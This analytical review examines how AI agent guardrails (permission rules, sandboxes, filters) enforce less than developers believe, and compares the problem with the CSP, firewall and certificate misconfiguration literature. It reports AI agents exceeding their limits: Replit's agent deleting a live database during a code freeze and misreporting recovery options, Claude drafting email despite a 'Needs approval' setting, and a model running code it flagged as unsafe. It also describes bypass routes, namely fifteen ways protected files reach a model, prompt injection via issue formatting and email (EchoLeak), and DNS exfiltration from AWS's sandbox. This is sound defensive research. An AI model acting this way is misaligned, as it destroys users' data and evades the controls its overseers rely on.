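Some rules are easy to sort. A deny rule can enforce "never publish this package" because it only has to match a command, while "never put customer secrets in logs" requires judging what counts as a secret and which outputs are logs. Many other rules name a command but add a condition, such as "publish only when cutting a release". A permission rule can't detect whether a release is under way, so it would have to block every publication or ask for approval every time. Permission rules also can't enforce "never commit passwords", because they match commands and paths but don't inspect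 file contents. A separate scanner could enforce that rule, but Yan counted only built-in controls.

Developers can't tell from a rule's firm wording whether a control enforces it. By the model's labels, 25% of the rules with "always" had a matching control, compared with 23% for "never", 19% for "do not", 11% for "only" and 7% for "must". The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these figures don't show that rules with "always" are more likely to have a matching control than rules with "must".

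The word search missed many rules. One practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, of which the search had extracted 63 (66.3%). It tended to miss rules phrased as plain statements and rules split across headings. Yan's percentages apply only to the kind of rule the search finds, and the missed rules could have controls more or less often. Most of the projects were new and obscure. When Yan repeated the classification on another published collection, the share of matches the model found rose from 16.6% to 25.1%. The exact share therefore depends on the sample, but matches were a minority in both.

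A match doesn't mean that a rule is enforced. Yan checked whether Claude Code had a suitable control in August 2026, but not whether the developer had turned it on or whether it worked. A deny rule that counts as a match may still fail to recognise the same program in another form, a weakness that Anthropic describes. A team may, however, enforce an unmatched rule with its own hook or a check on its servers. Written rules can also help without being enforced. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

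### What fixed checks could enforce

Developers who write some code can enforce many more rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied "symbolic guardrails", which are deterministic controls built with ordinary programming. They hand-sorted the policy requirements of three agents with narrow jobs (an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records). Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The figures were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, whose policy Hong and colleagues had generated with language models.

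Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most often, the software only had to check the values in a tool call before carrying it out. For example, it can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking the order of actions or where a piece of information came from.

This 74% is compatible with Yan's 4% to 16% because the two studies covered different agents and different means of enforcement. Yan examined what a developer could enforce in a general-purpose coding agent just by changing its settings, while Hong and colleagues examined what a programmer could enforce in an agent with a short list of known tools. Yan's model estimated that custom code could check another 51% of the CLAUDE.md rules, but nobody validated that estimate.

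Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without the fixed checks. The model had the full policy in its system prompt both times.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20%, plus 10% undetermined | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
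| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, 62% of runs broke a rule. The rate rose to 78% when the assistant had general-purpose web requests instead of a separate tool for each task. With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this result was guaranteed because Hong and colleagues used the same checks to detect violations and to block them. How often the models broke rules in their prompts is more informative. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the drop from 52% to 20% between them suggests that current models would do better.

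The agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them in every comparison, although the increase for the airline agent could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check blocks an agent that would otherwise have finished the task wrongly, the error message explains the violation and the agent can try a permitted alternative.

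Enforced controls take extra engineering work. Six of the airline agent's sixteen tools needed an extra input so that the software had something to check. The researchers could not write ten of the medical checks because they lacked the expertise to list, for example, the right dosage units for each drug. In the ticket example, the agent itself supplies one of these inputs, the customer's ID. A real airline should take the ID from the customer's login, because an attacker might otherwise persuade the agent to supply the ticket owner's ID.

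The remaining requirements concern matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. The airline's policy, for instance, forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a fixed check can't recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues mention that software could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That check is reliable, but it changes the rule, because a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" has explicitly asked for compensation and would get none.

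### Fifteen ways to read a protected file

Some rules are simple to state and need no judgement, yet the available controls can't enforce them. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, gives an example from a research group that uses Claude Code on a program for simulating fluid flow. Some source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. If the agent reads one, its contents enter the prompt and leave the machine. But the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to read every file, so Roy wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read the protected files.

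Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the model and worked out which controls in the group's configuration would block each one.

| Refused by | Routes | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Ordinary commands that name the file |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Shell commands whose text doesn't match the listed program names and paths |
| Permission rules only | 1 | Claude Code's own file-reading tool |
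| Neither | 5 | A build script, an MCP server, a hook, the compiler itself, and the project's version history |

The agent also ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the disk. The container blocked none of the fifteen routes, because the build needs the protected files to be inside it. Each route stands for a class of commands, and Roy didn't estimate how often an agent would use any of the routes, so the table doesn't show that the controls would stop two-thirds of attempts.

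Roy's rule is hard to enforce because it depends on which program is reading the file. The agent's shell starts the compiler, which runs under the same user account as the agent. A permission rule can specify a command or a path, and the sandbox can specify a path, but neither can specify who receives the file's contents. If the developer blocks the path for everything in the sandbox, the build fails. If the developer exempts the compiler, the agent can run it in a mode that prints the source file instead of compiling it. The developer can state the full rule in the instruction file, which is written in plain English, but the file doesn't enforce it.

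Better access control would solve only part of this. Roy describes a research system from 2026 whose rules can depend on which process started a program. Since the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. An exception for the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can use the exception too. Even a perfect check on which process opens the file would not stop its contents from leaking through the compiler's output, because error messages quote lines of source code and the finished program contains the models' numerical constants.

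An ordinary user could move the protected files to a second account that runs the builds and sends back filtered results, but the protection would then depend on the filter. Full error messages would expose some of the protected code, and a bare "passed" or "failed" wouldn't show the agent what to fix. An administrator who controls the whole machine has stronger tools, so Roy's conclusions apply only to users without that control.

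Roy's table rests on 30 judgements, one for each control on each route. Four come directly from the configured rules, five restate Anthropic's documentation, and Roy inferred the other 21. Roy had seen Claude Code refuse two of the routes in a trial with decoy files but didn't try the other thirteen, partly because a success on the real files would have disclosed their contents. Nobody else checked the judgements.

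The table can also go out of date. Roy assigns seven routes to the sandbox alone, and one of them uses redirection, a shell feature that feeds a file's contents to a command. According to Anthropic's current manual, recent versions of Claude Code check redirected files against the rules for reading, so both controls may now cover that route.

The history of Roy's deny list is firmer evidence because it comes from dated versions of a real configuration. In five weeks the list grew from 14 rules to 586 while protecting the same two locations. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it still added 30 rules, because Roy had blocked 15 commands for a protected directory and forgotten to block them for a single protected file. The falling count of new names was therefore a poor sign that the list was nearly complete. The rule format cannot require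 the same protection for the directory and the file, so Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets. Adding more command names would not close the five open routes, because they all go through programs that the rules already permit.

The long list also got in the way of ordinary work. Roy counted 64 refusals in about seven weeks. In 54 of them, Claude Code refused a whole chain of commands because a single command in it broke a rule. Roy classified only four refusals as involving protected files, though the sorting method may have undercounted these. Most of the others came from rules that confined the agent to certain places or stopped it from deleting things.

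Other coding agents have similar weaknesses. *ParseGap* (2026) tested eight production agents in November and found that every agent's permission checker approved some commands that broke its policy when they ran.

### When "needs approval" doesn't mean a person

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for how people could set an agent's permissions and found three recurring aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Each proposal pursued at least one of these, but none fully achieved all three. The aims conflict, and choosing between CLAUDE.md and permission rules involves much the same trade-off. Plain English is the easiest way to write a policy, but a model usually has to interpret it. A formal rule language avoids the interpretation but takes effort to learn. Only six of the proposals clearly let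 users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Claude offered three settings for each tool, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers set email drafting to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking them. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

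They concluded that a model sometimes decides whether to ask the user. The product is closed, so they couldn't inspect the mechanism, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. But the missing prompt shows that the setting's name overstated the control. Users would expect a fixed trigger and a human decision, but sometimes they got neither. The only stricter setting was "Blocked", which made the tool useless.

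Codex also had an automatic reviewer, but it was a separate setting that was off by default, so users could tell when a model was making the decisions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude Cowork told users that a folder permission would last only for the current task, but the permission still applied if someone reopened that task later. These observations come from a small number of sessions, and the vendors may have changed their products since.

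### What an unenforced rule reveals about its author

Yan argues that CLAUDE.md encourages false confidence, because a developer can write a security rule and get no sign of whether anything enforces it. That is plausible, but Yan read the files without interviewing their writers. Someone who wrote "never put customer secrets in logs" may have meant it as advice to the model and set up a scanner elsewhere to catch leaks, so a missing control doesn't show that the rule's author expected one.

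## Studies of misconfiguration and of what developers believe

The gap between what a settings file shows and what its author believed existed before language models. Security researchers have found thousands of controls that were present but had no effect. In a few studies, they also watched developers work or asked them what they thought.

A developer with an ineffective control may not know about the danger (ignorance), may know about it but wrongly believe that the control deals with it (misplaced confidence), or may see the gap and leave it open because closing it is not worth the trouble (knowing acceptance). Only misplaced confidence is a misreading of a guarantee, but all three can produce the same settings file.

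### A browser defence that rarely defended

In a cross-site scripting attack, someone inserts their own script into a website's page, and visitors' browsers run it as if the site had written it. Content Security Policy (CSP) defends against this by letting the site send the browser a list of sources from which scripts may load. The browser blocks scripts from any other source.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched an index of about 100 billion web pages and found 26,011 different Content Security Policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. An attacker could trivially bypass 94.72% of the policies.

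Most of the failures were easy to see. In 90.63% of the policies, the site allowed either scripts from any host or scripts written directly into the page, which is how an injected script often arrives. The keyword that permits scripts in the page is "unsafe-inline", a name that warns developers of the risk. But many sites depended on such scripts and would have had to rewrite their pages to do without the keyword, so some of these developers probably knew what protection they were giving up.

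Developers who wrote stricter policies are more likely to have misplaced confidence in them. Attackers could get around at least half of those policies, usually because the developer had approved a whole domain without knowing everything it hosted. For example, some web services return a script that begins with a function name taken from the web address of the request. An attacker who can add a script tag to the page can request that address with a command in place of the function name, and the browser runs the result because it comes from an approved domain. Of the 15 domains that sites approved most often for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use, and developers could not have learned this from the policy itself.

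Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep such a list safe for a complex application, and proposed replacing it. In their design, the site generates an unguessable token for each page and attaches it to its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry the token, but those scripts can load others, so the developer doesn't have to list every source. They deployed this design in a popular application, which shows that it is feasible but not how many other sites would set it up correctly.

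Weichselbaum and colleagues found that 99.34% of hosts with CSP got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting, but some of those hosts may have wanted CSP for other purposes. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 1,233 that ever enforced a policy, 720 used it for something other than restricting scripts, such as forcing encrypted connections or stopping other sites from embedding their pages. The fairer figure is for policies that do try to restrict scripts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues found 94.68% of those ineffective.

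CSP also has a report-only mode, the equivalent of a guardrail's detect mode. Roth and colleagues found that 251 of the 449 sites that tested content restrictions this way never enforced any. Most sites that enforced a policy had not used report-only mode first. Mistakes also built up over time. More than 13% of the sites that tried to control scripts had approved domains that had expired, contained obvious typing errors or pointed to private network addresses. Anyone can register an expired domain and serve scripts from it. *Semantics-Based Analysis of Content Security Policy Deployment* also found that sites did not regularly update their policies to ban insecure practices.

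Roth and colleagues then wrote to sites that used an older protection against embedding and received over 100 replies. Many operators had found CSP complicated and given up, without knowing that parts of it were easy to use. Stock and Steffens (2021), in *Content Security Policy*, quote one who called it "a complex beast" and did not want to deal with it after trouble with the older protection. These operators deliberately avoided CSP, although they misjudged how hard it would be to use. The replies don't show what the owners of broken policies believed.

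### Firewalls and certificates

A firewall filters network traffic using a list of rules. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool checked the rule sets of 37 corporate Check Point firewalls for 12 serious errors. Many broke well-established security guidelines, and the more complex rule sets had more errors. Wool measured complexity by adding up the rules, the named network objects and the pairs of network interfaces. Several of the 12 errors involved implicit rules, which the software applied without showing them in the administrator's table, so an administrator could read every visible rule and still not know what the firewall let through.

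Newer versions of the software had fewer errors in that study, so the vendor's changes might have been helping. Wool repeated the work with 84 firewalls from two vendors in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010). Firewalls were still badly configured, and more complex configurations still had more errors, but newer versions no longer had fewer. Neither study recorded what the administrators thought their firewalls did.

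Studies of certificate checks come closer to showing what developers believe. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it should check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server. If it skips these checks, it may be encrypting its data for an attacker. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested software other than web browsers by intercepting its connections and presenting false certificates. They broke into the connections of Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud service, payment software from Amazon and PayPal, and a mobile banking app from Chase. They chose which programs to test, so the study doesn't give a failure rate for software in general.

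"The Most Dangerous Code in the World" blamed badly designed programming interfaces for programs' failure to check certificates properly. In the popular library cURL, the option for checking the server's name had a safe default of 2. A value of 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name. Developers who wanted the check on set the option to "true", which the software converted to 1, and so turned the protection off. A Java interface skipped the name check without any error when one field was empty. In both cases the connection worked and the data was encrypted, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem.

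A developer who sets an option for verifying the host to "true" almost certainly expects verification, so this is one of the rare cases where the code itself is good evidence of a misreading. The remedy was simple and didn't require developers to learn anything. cURL's maintainers first made the library reject the value 1, and later gave it the same effect as 2. The filter settings that mean opposite things on AWS and Microsoft could lead to the same mistake, but no comparable study has counted how many developers make it.

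### Developers who know about security and don't apply it

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina and colleagues had 20 computer science students build a registration system in a laboratory, including the code that stores users' passwords. A safe program keeps only a salted hash, the result of a one-way calculation that lets it check a password without storing it. The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely. None of the other students stored them securely.

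Many of the students explained that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. If so, they knowingly accepted the risk, but people also say such things to excuse an oversight. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore hired 43 freelance developers for a similar task, and reported in *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019) that freelancers, too, did not store passwords securely unless prompted. Some of those who tried used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, in the belief that it protected the passwords. The experiments found that developers didn't treat security as part of the job unless prompted, and that even then some chose a method that did much less than they believed.

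Experience does little to prevent such mistakes. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) gave 109 developers from four countries short Java puzzles and asked them what the code would do. Some puzzles contained a blindspot, a library function that developers tend to misunderstand in a way that makes their code vulnerable. The developers did worse on these puzzles, and neither more programming experience nor higher scores on cognitive tests predicted who would notice the problem. The method is useful because, unlike a count of bad settings, it compares what developers expect code to do with what it actually does.

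Developers still need to ask AI coding assistants for security. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini. None of the developers put a security requirement in the first prompt, even when they had just described the relevant danger in the interview. They tended to think about security later, when reviewing the code, if they had time. As in the blindspot study, a developer's background did not reliably predict the result.

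Bappy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. These developers had misplaced confidence in AI-assisted code rather than in a guardrail.

### What AI practitioners think their safeguards do

No known study asks developers what they expect a guardrail to stop and compares their answers with what it actually stops. Several studies from 2026 address related questions.

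Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the survey respondents, 73% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only partial understanding or none. One said they understood only the output and "observable things". The survey didn't test anyone's understanding, so it's unclear how many of the 73% were overconfident.

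One developer in the interviews may have misread a permission prompt. The developer was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that should ask before acting, and refused several requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the developer felt it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that Codex may have found a permitted alternative, and the developer couldn't tell which had happened. Someone who refuses a command may mean "don't do this in any way", but the software blocks only that command.

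Much of the carelessness about permissions looks deliberate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users choose this setting, which they call "YOLO mode", and accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks (2026)*, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three read the prompts carefully. These users may still underestimate the risk, but few of them can believe they are reviewing every action.

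Security-operations staff monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, so they should be harder to fool than most. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations about using language models in their work. The safeguards they recommended were often not the ones they had:

| Safeguard | What staff recommended | What they reported doing |
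|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant documents to the prompt, to reduce invented answers | Came up in almost every interview | One person used it |
| Further training on the organisation's own data | Several proposed it | Nobody had done it |
| Running models on private servers, to prevent leaks | Almost all thought it would solve the problem | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work |
| Human review of answers | Most wanted it | Common, but a few admitted to skipping it |

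This gap is mostly not a misreading, because the staff knew which safeguards were missing. Some explained that they lacked the data or expertise to train a model. Most of these measures also aim at accuracy or privacy and are not guardrails in the sense of filters or permission rules.

The private-server row may contain a real misreading. Running a model privately keeps the data away from an outside provider, and one manager said that leakage was then "not a big risk". But a colleague whose job was to test systems by attacking them warned that attackers can target a private model too. For example, a prompt injection could make it reveal one customer's records to another. Several interviewees also recognised the general danger of misplaced trust. One manager described how people start to trust a model's answers, skip one review, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that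 nobody has approved.

### What two development teams had relied on

The most direct evidence about developers comes from two penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products in 2025, then asked the development teams what protection they had put in place (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

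One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. It started work when a repository's owner put a special tag on a report. The team treated the tag as approval, and told the testers that users who add it "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the report's formatting. The owner would then approve the harmless page they saw, while the assistant acted on the raw text, which included the instructions.

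The team had also limited the assistant to a list of approved shell commands. It based the list on the commands the assistant had used most in benchmark tests, and left out obviously dangerous ones such as the one that deletes files. Two of the approved commands could start other programs. The team had blocked one option that did this but missed another with much the same effect. Developers make the same mistake when they approve a whole domain in CSP, because they approve something familiar without checking everything it can do.

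Finally, the team relied on its company's cloud systems, which were monitored and had safely hosted other applications. The monitoring failed to flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The testers took control of the container and reached stored copies of other customers' repositories. The cloud controls may have protected the older applications well, but the team had assumed they would also protect a system that runs code on a stranger's instructions.

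The second product let users build their own agents. Its developers had added few restrictions because they assumed users would add their own safeguards before putting an agent into production. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that AI developers often delegate security to a model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. Two products are weak evidence for "often". The teams also gave their explanations after the tests embarrassed them, and the remark about consent may have been partly about who was to blame. Still, it is hard to see the misplaced trust in the cloud systems as a risk knowingly accepted, because a team that had seen that gap would have had little reason to leave other customers'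 code within reach.

### Does protection make people careless?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when something makes an activity safer. Sagan relied partly on this idea when he warned about extra guards at nuclear sites. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User (2026)* applies it to AI agents. If software can easily undo an agent's mistakes, developers may let the agent act on a weaker understanding of what the user wants, especially if someone else pays for the repairs. The paper bases this argument on economics and road safety and has no data on developers.

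The evidence from road safety is mixed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied a Munich taxi company in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes. Drivers with these brakes drove more aggressively and did not have fewer accidents overall. But Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts saved lives in the United States, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others.

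James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) suggests how to reconcile such results. People are more likely to compensate when they notice the safety measure, when it affects them, when they can gain from taking more risk, and when they are free to change their behaviour. A driver feels anti-lock brakes working and can use them to go faster. Sandboxes for coding agents meet all four conditions. Developers turn the sandbox on themselves, it removes tedious approval prompts, and checking less lets them work faster. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

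Salerno and colleagues found that people were less careful when protections were in place. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions were more likely to grant a request in such an environment. One respondent wanted agents confined to chosen folders to avoid having to watch them constantly. But a third of respondents had become less careful over time, mostly through familiarity, so some of the inattention would have happened without any new protection.

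Relaxing inside a sandbox is also often reasonable. Suppose a developer who reads every request catches half of the harmful ones, so 50% get through. The developer then turns on a sandbox that stops 90% of harmful shell commands, and starts catching only one in ten of the rest. Now 9% of harmful shell commands get through, which is far better than before. But if the sandbox doesn't cover requests to outside tools, 90% of harmful requests get through on that route. In total, the developer is worse off only if more than about half of the harmful requests use the uncovered route:

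$$0.09(1-u) + 0.90u > 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u > 0.51$$

Here $u$ is the share of harmful requests that use the route outside the sandbox. An attacker who knows about that route can raise $u$ to 1 by sending every harmful request through it. Carelessness is therefore most dangerous when the developer also misunderstands what the sandbox covers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on this. It tested 113 Americans outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants allowed or denied every action, and others decided only on the requests a model picked out. The rest first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"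 for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Model picks which to ask about | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

Participants who set their own rules let the most actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when prompted. Those who strongly objected to an action had often banned it in advance, so the people who still received a prompt were more willing to approve it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is still 20 percentage points in the final column, which counts banned actions as stopped.

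Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, as risk compensation predicts, but they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment, and the designs differed in several ways. The experiment shows that an extra control can come with weaker protection, but not why. Nobody has yet run the simpler test of giving developers the same agent with and without a visible filter and counting what they approve.

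### What carries over to AI

The causes of misconfiguration in conventional software are easy to find in AI products too. Azure's filter lets requests through when it fails, just as the Java interface skipped its check without raising an error. Teams can leave a guardrail in detect mode, just as more than half of the sites that tried out CSP restrictions left them in report-only mode. Eykholt and colleagues found a version of Wool's complexity problem in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its permissions apply at several levels with complicated precedence rules, so a policy can pass an automatic audit even if it doesn't match what its author meant.

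The remedies that worked should also work for AI guardrails, at least for fixed settings. cURL's maintainers removed a trap instead of warning developers about it. An AI vendor could likewise refuse to start a prompt-attack filter that has no text to examine. Eykholt and colleagues similarly argue for ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with one call, since most developers aren't experts in prompt injection. The password experiments also suggest that explicitly asking developers for security helps, although it doesn't guarantee that they'll use a good method.

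The comparison doesn't hold for controls that rely on a model's judgment. Researchers can call a program broken if it accepts a certificate that doesn't belong to the intended server, but a classifier's threshold has no such correct value. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails (2025)* compared commercial guardrails, including those of Azure and Bedrock, and found that stronger security often made a product less usable. A bank might accept many false alarms to avoid one fraudulent transfer, while a shop that issues small refunds might reasonably set the same filter much more loosely.

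*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails (2026)* makes this choice an input to its method. The developer sets the highest acceptable miss rate, and the software looks for instructions to the judging model that let through the most harmless traffic while staying below that rate. It also provides a statistical certificate based on a finite sample. Two developers who accept different miss rates can correctly end up with different configurations.

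A survey like the CSP one could therefore count guardrails that are switched off, unattached to any route or set to fail open. It couldn't count wrong thresholds unless the researchers knew what each developer was trying to achieve. To measure belief, a researcher could show developers the online shop's settings and ask whether the $95 refund would go through, much as the blindspot study did with Java code. For the input filter, the researcher would have to ask what share of attacks the developer expects it to miss, because asking whether it stops attacks is too crude. The researcher would then measure that share on the same traffic.

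## Incidents in which a control did less than its name suggested

An incident can show both what people expected a control to do and what it actually did, because users complain in public and the maker then explains what happened. Replit, AWS, Microsoft and Meta have each confirmed the main facts of the cases below.

A control can do less than people expected either because they expected more than its maker stated, which is a misreading, or because an ordinary software fault kept it from doing what the maker stated. The two look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires the maker's wording from before the incident, because makers sometimes revise it afterwards.

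### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a platform on which people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out and had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to leave the live system alone. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

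A company can enforce a code freeze by removing everyone's permission to change the live product. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests that Replit had no such mode at the time. Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use the product for real work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He seems to have misread the strength of the freeze, and his post is unusually direct evidence of what a user believed, although he wrote it after the loss.

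The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the data wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Users can also underestimate a recovery feature and give up on it even though it works.

Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit improved its recovery feature and began automatically separating the development database, where the agent works, from the production database, which holds the real data. The aim was "to prevent this categorically", according to the post as reproduced by NDTV. Separation replaces an instruction with a limit on what the agent can reach. That limit holds as long as the agent has no other way into the production database, such as a password left in the project's files.

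### AgentCore's sandbox mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a code interpreter, which runs the code an agent writes. The developer chooses how much of the network that code can reach. AWS originally advertised the Sandbox setting as "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust (2026), a security company that tested it.

Researchers found that code in the AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter sandbox could still make Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which translate a site's name into a numerical address. These lookups can carry small amounts of data to and from whoever controls the name, and the researchers used them to send commands into the sandbox and take files out. An ordinary test would have missed this because, when the researchers tried to contact an outside server, the connection appeared to fail even though the lookup had already reached them. Infosecurity Magazine's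 *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* adds that the environment still reported that network access was disabled.

An attacker would first have needed to get malicious code into the sandbox, perhaps by prompt injection, and could then have taken only what the interpreter had permission to read. But the default role in AWS's starter toolkit allowed access to every file in the account's S3 storage and every password in its secrets manager.

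AWS took more than seven months to settle on a response:

- **September 2025:** BeyondTrust reported the problem, and AWS reproduced it.
- **November 2025:** AWS released a fix, then withdrew it "due to other factors".
- **December 2025:** AWS told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead.
- **March 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings. AWS stated that the service was operating as expected and that the sandbox needed DNS to reach S3.
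- **April 2026:** AWS closed the DNS route after all.

The manual no longer describes sandbox mode as completely isolated. According to AWS's *Resource management*, the mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services". AWS also offers an automated check for private networking, documented in *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*. An interpreter in sandbox mode fails this check, as does one with full internet access.

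Whether this case was a misreading depends on the date. A developer who relied on the original wording had understood it correctly, so the failure was a broken guarantee, even though AWS called the behaviour intended. AWS later changed the wording but not the behaviour, and a developer who still believed in complete isolation after that was misreading the sandbox's scope. Even before the change, a developer who knew that AWS had built the mode to reach S3 at customers' request had reason to doubt the word "complete".

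### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the policy worked. The tester sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

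On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot was using confidential emails. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Windows Central quotes Microsoft as acknowledging that Copilot was summarising emails despite both the label and the policy. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

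This was an ordinary software fault. Customers expected Copilot to leave the emails alone, as Microsoft had promised, and Microsoft agreed that it should have. Even a careful administrator could have missed the fault, because a test on a message in any other folder would probably have passed. Office 365 for IT Pros criticises Microsoft's own testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. The damage is hard to judge. TechInformed found no information in copies of Microsoft's incident notices about when the defect began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

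### EchoLeak

A year earlier, the same product had a weakness involving several protections. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs discovered that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the instructions could make Copilot put confidential information in its answer in a form that the employee's own software would send to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

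*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that should have prevented the attack. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a Content Security Policy limited which sites the chat window could load content from. The classifier missed the email because the message was worded like normal business correspondence. The link filter didn't recognise every form of link. The security policy allowed a Microsoft service that could contact other sites, much like the approved domains that undermined many websites' policies.

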